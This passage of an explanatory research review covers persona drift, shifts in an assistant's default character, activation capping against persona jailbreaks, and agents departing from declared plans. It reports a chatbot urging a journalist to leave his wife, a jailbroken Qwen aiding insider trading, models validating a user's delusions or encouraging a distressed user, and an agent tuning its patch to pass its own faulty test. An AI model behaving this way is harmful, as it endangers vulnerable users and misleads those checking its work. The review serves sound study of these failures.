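Ratings for knowledge, style and in-character consistency all fell as the dialogues went on. In the goal-oriented dialogues, they were significantly lower by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they became significantly lower only in the last rounds. Each dialogue ran in two orders, so unsuitable questions at the end are unlikely to explain the fall. The judge, a small open model, gave the same score as a human rater on 64% of 50 replies and came within one point on 94%. This agreement is good enough for averages, though the human rater was one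 of the researchers.

### Why practical requests do more damage

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that practical requests pull the model away from its persona because it has to carry out a task and play a part at the same time. An interviewer's questions remind the model of its persona by asking Gaston about himself in nearly every message, while a user who asks about shortbread provides no such reminder. The difference between the two kinds of dialogue remained when the researchers compared them at equal token counts, so it isn't caused by one kind being longer.

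But some of the difference may come from the questions rather than from lasting damage to the character. A request for a recipe gives Gaston less room to be vain than a question about his proudest achievement, so his answer can get a lower rating for style even if the persona is intact. We can check this with the test questions, which were the same after both kinds of dialogue. Answers to questions about the character's own life and expertise got worse after both, with no significant difference. In the personality tests, the only difference was that traits moved closer to those of the model without a persona after goal-oriented dialogues.

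A hundred rounds of errands probably do somewhat more harm than a hundred rounds of interview, but less than the ratings of the replies suggest. The interview result is more surprising because, by the end of the interview, the context contained a hundred answers in Gaston's voice, yet the model still played him less well than it had with no history.

### Back to the assistant

The personality tests covered the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. As the dialogues continued, the personas' traits moved away from the values expected for each character and towards those of the same model without a persona.

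Gaston's word choice and the plain model's also became more alike. At the start, words like "Magnificent" distinguished Gaston's answers from those of the plain model, which used phrases like "as an AI" more often. After the full dialogues, a pattern-finding program detected 41% fewer such differences.

Refusals may be the clearest evidence, because judge and human agreed on 98% of them. At first, the personas were more willing than the plain model to answer harmful requests, but this difference shrank as the dialogues went on. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, initially responded in character to a question about causing someone pain, but refused outright after 102 rounds of interview. Refusals of harmless requests did not move towards the plain model's behaviour. The personas refused these more often than the plain model from the start, and refused more and more of them as the interviews went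 on.

This means that the characters mostly turn into a polite assistant instead of behaving randomly. After Gaston fades, for example, the assistant still recalls being called Gaston. The change helps some users, because personas gave worse answers to general requests than the plain model did, and this gap closed as the character faded during the interviews. The judge and the human agreed only slightly on the quality of these answers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The change doesn't help a student whose tutor is supposed to teach by asking questions and has started to give the answers away.

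Training may pull the character back towards the model's default behaviour, or the persona description may stop affecting the output. Either would make the model behave more like the same model without a persona, so the movement towards the plain model doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Do larger models drift more?

*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reported that larger models drift more. The researchers had two copies of a model discuss 36 personal themes taken from a psychology experiment on how strangers become close. After 12, 24 and 36 themes, the models filled in fourteen questionnaires covering 40 scales. The researchers then counted the scales on which scores had not changed significantly.

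The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 kept 23 of the 40 stable, but the 70-billion and 405-billion versions kept only 6 and 7. The number fell less from the small to the medium model in the other two families, from 27 to 19 for Mixtral and from 20 to 16 for Qwen2. GPT-4o kept 5 stable.

Choi and colleagues attribute the fading of an assigned character to biographical details that the models invented. The larger models made up regrets, families and embarrassing memories, which stayed in the context as facts about who they were. Small models often declined to answer personal questions, saying they were AIs, and they stayed stable partly because they had hardly taken on a character.

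The size comparison also assigned no persona, so it measured how far a model moved from its own first answers. A character who gains a childhood backstory over 36 questions hasn't necessarily become inconsistent. Counting significant changes can also make a model with erratic answers look stable, because the noise hides its drift. When Choi and colleagues did assign personas to the two models that had drifted most, the results were mixed. LLaMA 3.1 405B kept 10 to 16 scales stable, compared with 7 without a persona. GPT-4o kept 2 stable with outgoing, goal-oriented personas and 6 with emotionally sensitive ones.

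Luz de Araujo and colleagues did assign personas, and they found the opposite effect of size. Larger models lost less of their character between the first round and the last, though even the largest lost a significant amount. Both results can be true because inventing a past and losing an assigned character are different failures. The 2025 result is more relevant to assigned characters.

Newer models don't always keep an assigned character better than older ones. In the first ADHD study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, observers' ratings of the high-ADHD persona fell by 5.5 points for GPT-5.1, 4.8 for the older Llama 3.3 70B and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *ContextEcho* (2026), which studied the default assistant character, likewise found that neither a model's family nor its use of reasoning predicted how much it drifted. The steep decline that Leins and colleagues measured shows that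 the problem still existed in September 2026.

### Telling the causes apart

The studies suggest four causes for the fading: the model attends less to the prompt, imitates recent text, agrees with the other speaker, and tends to return to the default character it learned in training. Suppose a model plays a shy character named Nora in a long conversation with a boastful man who wants her to agree that her father's house should be sold. Each cause would change her in a different way.

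| Cause | What Nora would turn into | What would identify the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Less attention to the prompt | An ordinary assistant | She stops fading if the prompt's share of attention stays constant |
| Imitation of recent text | A boaster | A partner with another style changes her in another way |
| Agreement with the speaker | A shy woman who wants to sell | She changes only on matters where he shows a preference |
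| Pull of the trained default | An ordinary assistant | She keeps fading even when the prompt's share stays constant |

The evidence for imitation is fairly good when two models talk to each other. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the model took up its partner's style without seeing the instruction behind it. Luo and Laban changed the transcript's labels so that each model saw every earlier message marked as its own or its partner's, but kept the words and their order the same. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, this reduced drift, and human checkers no longer found models echoing their partners. The models seem to have partly lost track of which lines were theirs. A shortage of attention caused by length can't explain the improvement, because the conversations had the same length limit with either kind of label.

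Imitating a partner can't explain what happened to Gaston, because his users had no persona for him to copy. Most of them also didn't express an opinion for him to agree with. Agreement may add to drift in other characters, particularly those whose views or habits a polite speaker would avoid, but none of these studies isolated its effect.

A model can also imitate its own earlier replies. If Gaston writes one recipe in a neutral voice, that recipe becomes an example for the next one, much as a wrong total led to more wrong totals in the running-sum experiment. Researchers could test this by replacing all of his earlier replies with ones fully in character and checking whether the character still fades. The interviews come close to this test, and their result suggests that a history mostly in character slows the fading but doesn't prevent it.

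Separating the effect of attention decay from that of the trained default is the hardest part. One approach is to limit the history so that the prompt always competes with the same amount of text. Merrill and Srivastava cut the transcript to 1,024 tokens, though for practical reasons. With personas assigned by prompt alone, the share of lines that a classifier attributed to the right speaker changed by at most 0.04 between the start and end of a meeting for Llama 3.1 70B, but by 0.14 to 0.18 for GPT-OSS-120B. The change for GPT-OSS-120B is only weak evidence that attention decay isn't the sole cause, because it varied so much between the simulated institutions.

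Another approach is to test a persona with even fewer signs of ADHD than the default assistant, which shows few. A distractible persona would become less distractible whether the prompt's influence weakened or the model was drawn towards its default. A persona with fewer signs than the default should slowly gain some if the model is moving towards that default. In the first ADHD study, observers' ratings of such a persona rose by 0.19 points, but those of the model without a persona rose by 0.40, so the rise is weak evidence of that movement. This test would also confirm only the direction of movement. To find the cause, researchers would still have to hold the prompt's share of attention constant, as Li and colleagues' method nearly allows, and see whether the character kept moving towards the default.

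*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes the assistant as a loosely specified fictional character and argues that models left to talk without a human settle into whatever mode training reinforced most. That would draw a model away from an assigned character and back to its default. But the training that creates the default may also help a model keep to a prompt that departs from it, since Li and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B gave its system prompt more attention after training on human feedback. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that the default itself shifts with the subject of the conversation.

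## How an assistant's default character shifts

Gaston faded into a polite assistant, which is also a character. Training makes this character the model's default, so no prompt has to assign it, but it can still change during a run.

An early case was Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* recounts a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot's replies to the journalist Kevin Roose grew more and more bizarre. The chatbot said it wanted to hack other computers and encouraged Roose to leave his wife.

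### A character with gaps

A language model begins as a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no default personality. It imitates whoever seems to have written the text it is given. Developers then train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant until it reliably continues the assistant's side. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this second stage as selecting and refining one of the many characters the base model can play.

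The blogger nostalgebraist argued in *the void* (2025) that developers left this character badly underspecified. When they first trained a model to play a helpful AI, the training text contained no examples of one because none existed. Training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless leaves open whether the assistant ever gets bored, or what it thinks of the person it is helping. The model has to fill these gaps from the context and the rest of its training text. Later models were also trained on text about earlier chatbots. According to a reader's summary in *Jan's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argued that the character's full traits emerged only as such text entered the training data.

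Marks and colleagues at Anthropic give examples that look like this kind of filling in. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained people's craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When a researcher started Claude Opus 4's thinking with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model supplied the goal of making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Its assistant training seems unlikely to have rewarded that answer.

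If the argument is right, a long conversation should be able to change the assistant, because each message adds material that can fill the gaps in its character. One commenter on the essay objected that the character may have more substance than this. Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can also change much of its other behaviour, which suggests that its traits are connected. The same commenter proposed a test in which developers would train a model to match everything Abraham Lincoln wrote. Lincoln was a real person with a coherent character, so if the invented assistant had a problem that the Lincoln model lacked, that would point to poor specification.

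In April 2026, nostalgebraist wrote in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* that the personas of newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 seemed less coherent than those of older ones. This observation is an impression from reading samples, and some of it concerns writing style, where less repetition isn't necessarily a fault.

### A direction inside the model

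*The Assistant Axis* looked for the assistant's default character inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. While a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, and compare a model's position when it plays a ghost with its position when it plays its default character.

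The researchers drew up 275 roles, including consultant, debugger, ghost and bard. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, which gave 1,200 replies. One question asked how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work. A judge model filtered out replies that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get one vector $r_i$ for each role. They then asked the same questions with a neutral prompt or none, which gave a vector $a$ for the default assistant. The axis is the difference between the assistant and the average of the $N$ roles that the model fully played:

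$$v = a - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

The vector $v$ points from the average role towards the assistant. The researchers locate a later reply by averaging its activations and measuring how far the average extends in the direction of $v$.

A separate statistical method, which finds the direction along which the roles differ most, gave a similar direction in all three models. Reviewers, evaluators and consultants were near the assistant's end, and bards and ghosts were near the other end.

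The direction also affects what the model writes. When Qwen was prompted to act as a debugger and a user asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the direction, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing base models towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants. The assistant therefore seems to build on helpful human characters that the model learned before assistant training, as Marks and colleagues' account would predict.

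### Which conversations move the assistant

To see how the default character shifts during a conversation, the researchers had other models play the user for up to 15 turns. The conversations covered four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like exchanges, and philosophical discussions about AI. Each subject had five invented users with 20 topics each, for 100 conversations per subject. The tested models had no system prompt, so any shift was in their default character.

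All three models stayed close to the assistant's end of the axis in coding and writing conversations. They moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, regardless of which of three models played the user. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept a model near its default. It moved away when the user confided something painful, asked for writing in a particular voice, or complained that the model was still hedging about its own nature.

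The researchers also tested how well the meaning of a user's message predicted the model's position in its next reply. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. The test doesn't fully establish this because it left out the previous position. A distressed message on turn ten usually follows other distressed messages, which may also have affected the model's position.

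A case study fits their conclusion, though. Under a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), Qwen played an information broker who helps with insider trading and moved far from the assistant's end. Several ordinary questions about how to research investments brought it back. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had gone along with the earlier unethical requests. If later messages can undo a shift this easily, "drift" may be misleading, because it suggests something building up. The explanation resembles the one for the ADHD personas, which hardly faded when the questions stayed on the right situations.

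Across many roles, a model's distance from the assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers on the next turn, between 0.39 and 0.52. But distance isn't harmful in itself. Qwen gave harmful answers more often as a demon than as an angel, though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant. In one simulated conversation, a user who had come to believe that Qwen was conscious mentioned that relatives were worried, and Qwen replied that the user was not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama encouraged a distressed user who talked about leaving the world behind.

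### Limiting the activations

Knowing the direction makes it possible to stop a model from moving too far along it. *The Assistant Axis* calls its method activation capping. Let $h$ be the activations at one layer, $v$ the axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ the lowest position allowed. The software replaces $h$ as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

The term $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the current position along the axis. If the limit is 10 and the position is 12, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the position is 4, the minimum is −6, so the software adds 6 units in the assistant's direction to reach 10. The parts of the activations that don't lie along the axis stay the same.

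The researchers set the limit at about the assistant's average position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. In tests on 1,100 jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. The jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time without capping, so more than a quarter would still succeed with it. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and some rose slightly.

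The researchers chose the limit and the layers by trying many combinations on these same tests, so the results could be somewhat worse on new ones. The four ability tests didn't measure fiction writing or role-play, and a model held near the assistant's end might do worse at both. The evidence for long conversations comes from a few case studies in which the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping on. Qwen no longer endorsed the delusions, and Llama recognized the signs of distress.

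Only someone who can change a model's internal calculations can use the method. The three models were also fairly small. Two had no reasoning training, and Qwen's reasoning was switched off. It is unknown whether capping would work as well on the leading models of late 2026.

### Questions to a copied coding session

Coding kept the assistant's character steady in the simulated chats, but those chats had at most 15 turns. *ContextEcho*, published in May 2026 and later expanded, used 57 real work sessions donated by 29 people. Most involved programming, with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, and the longest had 2,484 user messages. As in the guessing game, the researchers asked each question in a copy of the session, cut off at a chosen point. For comparison, they also asked it after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure.

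Their main test used five questions, such as what the model's favourite programming language was and whether it ever tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaimed personal preferences in the usual assistant manner scored 3, and one that simply named Python as a favourite scored 0. The shift is the difference between the two average scores:

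$$\Delta = \bar{J}_{\text{filler}} - \bar{J}_{\text{session}}$$

The researchers compared 23 models on a single Claude Code session, which they cut at 12 points for all but one model. Seventeen of the models scored at least 0.30 lower after the session than after filler. The change was confined to certain kinds of question. In six of the models that had shifted, the average shift was only 0.09 on questions like "Who are you?", and there was practically none on questions about arithmetic or capital cities. The models still identified themselves correctly but talked about themselves in a more personal way.

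The shift often appeared early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shifted by 0.68 at the first step, and Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 by step 25. Across all 57 sessions, the shift was present by the first measurement, about a tenth of the way in, and declined slightly after that. The standard test gave models only a fixed-length stretch of the session, which could have hidden a gradual build-up, but repeating the test with the complete text also showed no growth.

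When a session outgrows the context, the software condenses its older parts into a summary, a step called compaction. Most of the conversation disappears, but across 169 compactions, the assistant's average shift from its default character fell by only 0.03, too little to distinguish from no change.

### What the score counts as a shift

Text from an unrelated session shifted the answers about as much as the model's actual session did, and so did the actual session in shuffled order. Real work in the context had this effect regardless of which session it came from, so these results don't show that a long history of work gradually erodes the assistant's default character. In the tests on all 57 sessions, which used Claude Sonnet 5, the shift was 0.20 compared with filler but 0.68 compared with an empty context. Meaningless text alone therefore seems to have caused most of the change from a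 fresh chat.

Imitation could explain part of the shift. In the comparison of 23 models, every model received a transcript that Claude had written, presented as the model's own earlier conversation. Claude Code sessions also shifted the same model roughly twice as much as Codex sessions did. This pattern is consistent with models copying the voice in their context, although other differences between the sessions could also explain it.

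A bigger problem is that the scale assumes one particular idea of an assistant. A developer might be happy for its model to have a favourite programming language, and naming one breaks no promise and misleads nobody about a fact. The models also started from very different places:

| Model | After filler | After the session | After the session and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 |
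| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 |

Opus 4.1 scored only 0.88 after filler, so it had little room to fall, which may be why it looks like the most stable of the four. GPT-4o was one of the models that shifted, but it still scored 2.57 after the session, far above Opus 4.1 in either condition.

The last column shows the effect of a short exchange, about 78 tokens long, that the researchers inserted once between the session and the question. In one message, the user reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences. In a second, the user demonstrates a one-line answer to a request for a command. Scripted replies acknowledge both messages. For Sonnet 4.5, the effect showed no sign of weakening over the next 20 turns.

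*ContextEcho* describes the reminder as restoring the assistant, but its effect seems stronger than that, since Opus 4.1 scored three times as high with it as with filler. The reminder also nearly gives the model the answers, because it tells the model that it has no preferences just before a question about its preferences. In a test with Sonnet 5, the average score was 1.54 with nothing inserted and 2.91 with the reminder. A similarly structured exchange about converting units, with nothing about the assistant's character, raised the score to 2.00, so part of the benefit comes from any brief, orderly interruption.

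The size of the shift also depends on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 gave the same score to 61% of answers in a sample, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). For Sonnet 5, the average shift across all 57 sessions was 0.17 according to one judge model and −0.12 according to another, so even its direction depended on the judge. The judges agreed better on which models shifted most. In September 2026, the researchers added newer models and found a shift of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. Recent models clearly differ in susceptibility, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

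The practical harm depended on the task. When asked for a single command with no introduction, the four Claude models in the table typically wrote between 2 and 8 times as much after the session as after filler, and they broke the format more often. Tool use in continued tasks was no worse. The researchers stopped the session at 25 points and had three models choose the next tool call. All three chose better details, such as file names, with the real session in their context than with text from another model's unrelated session. This advantage almost disappeared when the next step belonged to a different task from the preceding text, so it came from information about the work and not from the change in character.

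*ContextEcho* also tried to connect its scores to the Assistant Axis. After a coding session, the researchers pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end of the axis. Its internal position recovered as intended, but its answers scored 0.24 lower. They pushed at only one layer and didn't use capping, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier experiments. But it suggests that the axis and the questions measure different things, and that a model could pass one check for its default character and fail the other.

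### Two copies of the same model

If the latest message largely determines how the assistant behaves, small habits could reinforce themselves when two copies of one model talk, because the model writes every message that influences it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes a similar pattern that Anthropic observed in 2025. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone.

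An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. *Attractor States* looked for attractors in ordinary arguments by having models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one side in favour and the other against. The study converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation started much like those of other models but moved towards an end region typical of that model.

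The main score for how distinct these regions are is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between the endpoints of model $A$ and those of its nearest neighbour $B$ by the spread $W_A$ of $A$'s own endpoints. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the centres of the two groups, this equals

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2 + W_A + W_B}{W_A}$$

The researchers take a value above 1 as a sign of separation, but the formula always gives more than 1, and two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2. Five of the eight reported values are below 2.1. Repeated runs are better evidence, because they ended in similar regions with different random seeds. Models still separated when the prompt made both speakers neutral discussants.

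A judge model's ratings show what some of these regions are like. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, scoring 0.33 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Nemotron was intense and agreeable, while Grok 4.1 agreed least and rebutted most.

When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself. On a scale where 0 means a model ended where it does with its own copy and 1 means it reached its partner's usual endpoint, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. These values are hard to interpret because random variation alone would produce values around 0.5, and a model with more variable endpoints would look easier to move. Ratings of the replies show influence more directly. Claude Haiku's partners began to comment more on the conversation,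 and GPT-4o mini's partners became more flattering.

The assigned sides were less stable than the styles. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models drifted towards neutral positions whichever side they had to argue, and some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it. An assistant could therefore change its manner, and even the position it was supposed to defend, depending on which other models it works with.

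## Whether agents carry out their own plans

An agent told to put a clean mug in a coffee machine might write a six-step plan: go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine, and put the mug in it. A plan that left out the sink would be bad. The agent could also execute a good plan badly, for instance by leaving the sink with the mug still dirty. Or it could skip the sink, which is a justified revision if the agent has just seen that the mug is clean, and an unexplained departure if nothing in the run accounts for the change.

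Only the unexplained departure is the same kind of inconsistency as the one in Nora's age. Most tests of agents check only the final result, which doesn't distinguish these cases. An agent can ignore its plan and still succeed through luck or habit, and an agent that follows a bad plan will fail.

### A plan is only text

Most agents run in a loop called ReAct, in which the model reasons briefly before each action. The plan, if there is one, is a passage earlier in the context. The software does not require the next action to match the next step of the plan. The model produces each action the way it produces any other text, so the latest error message and the files the agent has just opened can outweigh the plan.

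*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a plan as advisory and suggests that it loses influence as a run gets longer, much as a persona description may in a long conversation. An advantage of the loop is that an agent choosing one action at a time can react when it finds no mug on the countertop.

### Comparing declared steps with actions

In September 2026, Oota, Herrera and colleagues published *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, which compares agents' plans with their later actions. The study tested three open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks were household chores from ALFWorld, website tasks from Mind2Web and WebArena, and real programming bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Each model wrote a plan, which an ordinary ReAct loop then received as text.

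A rule-based program checked each run. It dropped any step that had no corresponding action, matched the rest to the agent's actions, and allowed extra actions in between. A run passed only if all the remaining steps occurred in the declared order. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, by the number of steps in the plan.

| Benchmark | Model | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
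|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4-26B | 21.5 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6-35B | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4-26B | 28.2 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
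| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 24.7 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6-35B | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
| WebArena | Gemma-4-26B | 61.4 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 32.5 |

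Outside WebArena, every model departed from its plan in more than half of its runs. Adherence appears to fall sharply as plans get longer. On ALFWorld, Gemma's adherence fell from 91.7% for the shortest plans to 49.6% for plans of 4 to 5 steps and 4.8% for plans of 6 to 7. However, some of the table's cells contain few runs, and DeepSeek's figure for the shortest ALFWorld plans had a standard deviation of 38 points across three repetitions.

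Much of the decline follows from how the test works. A run passes only if it contains every step of the plan, so the formula for error-free runs applies here too. If each step has the same probability $p$ of being carried out, a plan of $n$ steps passes with probability $p^n$. DeepSeek passed on 36.7% of ALFWorld plans with about 4.5 steps, which implies that it carried out each step about 80% of the time. At that rate, it should pass on 23.5% of plans with about 6.5 steps, and it passed on 21.4%.

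The same calculation comes within about 7 points of the real figure in ten of the twelve rows, so most of the table shows no sign that agents follow each step less reliably when the plan is longer. The exceptions are Gemma and Qwen on ALFWorld. At 6 to 7 steps, the calculation gives Gemma a pass rate of 36%, but its actual rate was 4.8%. Gemma may have lost track of its longer plans, but those plans probably also belonged to harder tasks, and every run had a limit of 24 actions.

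The pass rates are rough. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on only 71 (kappa 0.35). The program agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.31 and 0.34).

A run printed by Oota and colleagues shows why it is hard to judge whether an agent carried out its plan. The task was to heat a tomato and throw it away, and the plan had two routes, one starting at the fridge and one at the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then took the tomato from the countertop and heated it. It was right to abandon the fridge route once it had found the tomato. But it then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave, and the printed record ends before it reaches the garbage can. A strict check of declared steps would count both the abandoned fridge route and the missing trip to the garbage can as departures from the plan, although only the missing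 trip is a lapse.

### Executors that enforce the plan

Oota and colleagues also replaced the ReAct loop with programs called executors, which control the order of the work. They built four:

- The predefined executor takes the agent through a fixed plan and never changes it.
- The sequential executor carries out one step at a time and lets the model revise the remaining steps after seeing the result.
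- The hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals and gives them to separate workers.
- The search executor has the model write up to four plans, tries each from a fresh start, and lets a judge model choose the best attempt.

With these executors, the agent can't skip a step unnoticed, but it can run out of actions before it finishes. The table shows the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4 completed under each arrangement.

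| Arrangement | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No written plan | 0.440 | 0.384 |
| Plan as text in the context | 0.480 | 0.360 |
| Predefined executor | 0.556 | 0.372 |
| Sequential executor | 0.633 | 0.395 |
| Hierarchical executor | 0.840 | 0.442 |
| Search executor | 0.918 | 0.400 |
| Executor chosen by the model for each task | 0.721 | 0.415 |

The study mainly compares a plan given as text with the best executor for each benchmark. With the best executor, success nearly doubled on ALFWorld, from 0.48 to 0.92, but rose only from 0.36 to 0.44 on SWE-bench Verified.

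The predefined executor is the purest test of how much agents gain from being made to keep to their plans, and it brought only a small improvement. Executors that also revise the plan, split up the work or try again brought larger gains. The search executor made more than three attempts per ALFWorld task on average, each in a freshly reset house, and a robot in a real kitchen couldn't reset the room this way. But extra attempts don't explain all of its advantage. When the researchers let the plain ReAct agent try three times and had the same judge pick the best attempt, search still did better on ALFWorld by 0.12 to 0.38, depending on the model.

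Completing the whole plan was also a poor predictor of success. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek with the sequential executor finished every step of its plan in all tasks but solved only 63% of them. With the hierarchical executor, it finished the whole plan in 37% of tasks and solved 84%. The hierarchical plans were about three times as long, so they may have included unnecessary steps.

A judge model rated the quality of DeepSeek's original ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, based on the goal, the available tools and the plan. The plans given as text averaged 2.84, and those for the search executor averaged 2.53, even though search solved almost twice as many tasks. Individual ratings barely correlated with success. This suggests that plan quality wasn't the main problem, or that a judge can't recognize a bad plan without seeing the house where the agent must carry it out.

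Models were not good at choosing the type of plan either. Their choices did no better than random ones that used each type equally often overall. On Mind2Web, even with the best executor, DeepSeek solved 5.7% of tasks, compared with 5.8% without a plan.

### Measuring compliance in coding

Coding agents often get their plan from a developer. Liu and colleagues studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software. Its standard instructions describe four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The runs used four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small.

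Where Oota and colleagues used a pass or fail, Liu and colleagues calculate a score from three parts. Let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan, $m$ the number of them, and $A$ the set of phases that occur in the run, including any that the plan doesn't mention. Let $L$ be the length of the longest series of planned phases that first occur in the right order. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\Phi \cap A|}{m}, \qquad \text{order} = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{m}{|\Phi \cup A|}$$

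$$\text{compliance} = (\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}$$

In one of the paper's examples, an agent started by writing and running a test for the bug. It did not look through the code until step 5, then patched it at step 8 and validated the patch at step 10. All four phases occurred, so coverage is 1. The phases, listed in the plan's order, first occurred at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing series in that list is 1, 8, 10, so the order score is 3/4. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, fidelity is 1, and compliance is $0.75^{1/3}$, or about 0.91.

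That is a high score for an agent that wrote a test before reading the code and failed to fix the bug. In another example, the agent went straight from navigation to the patch and submitted it. That run scores 0.5 for coverage and 0.5 for order, but still gets 0.63 overall. The formula also uses only the first occurrence of each phase, so an agent loses no points for switching back and forth between phases after it has gone through all four. These scores can't be compared with the pass rates of Oota and colleagues.

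GPT-5 mini often skipped the test for the bug on easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which looks more like sensible adaptation than inconsistency. Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added others, such as running the project's existing tests. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely.

For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, compliance was significantly higher in the runs that fixed the bug. But an easy bug makes it easier both to find a fix and to get through all four phases, so this doesn't prove that following the plan helped. The experiments in which Liu and colleagues changed the plan are better evidence.

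### Reminders, missing plans and poor plans

In one of the eight settings, the software repeated the standard plan every five steps. Agents with all four models fixed more bugs, but only those using DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan noticeably better. The reminders may therefore have helped more by bringing agents back to the repair after they had strayed into unrelated directories than by putting the phases in order.

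Removing the plan lowered every model's success rate. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, because they had apparently learned a similar routine in training and mostly followed it anyway. The drop was larger for the two DeepSeek models, although they had followed the plan less closely when they had it, so a plan can evidently help an agent that doesn't follow it strictly.

Each model also fixed between 11 and 34 bugs only when it had no plan. Most of these were due to chance. Liu and colleagues repeated the standard runs and removed bugs with unstable results, which left between 4 and 16 per model. In the cases they read, the agent with a plan had written a faulty test for the bug and then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the code. The models may also have seen some of the solutions in training, since the bugs are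 public.

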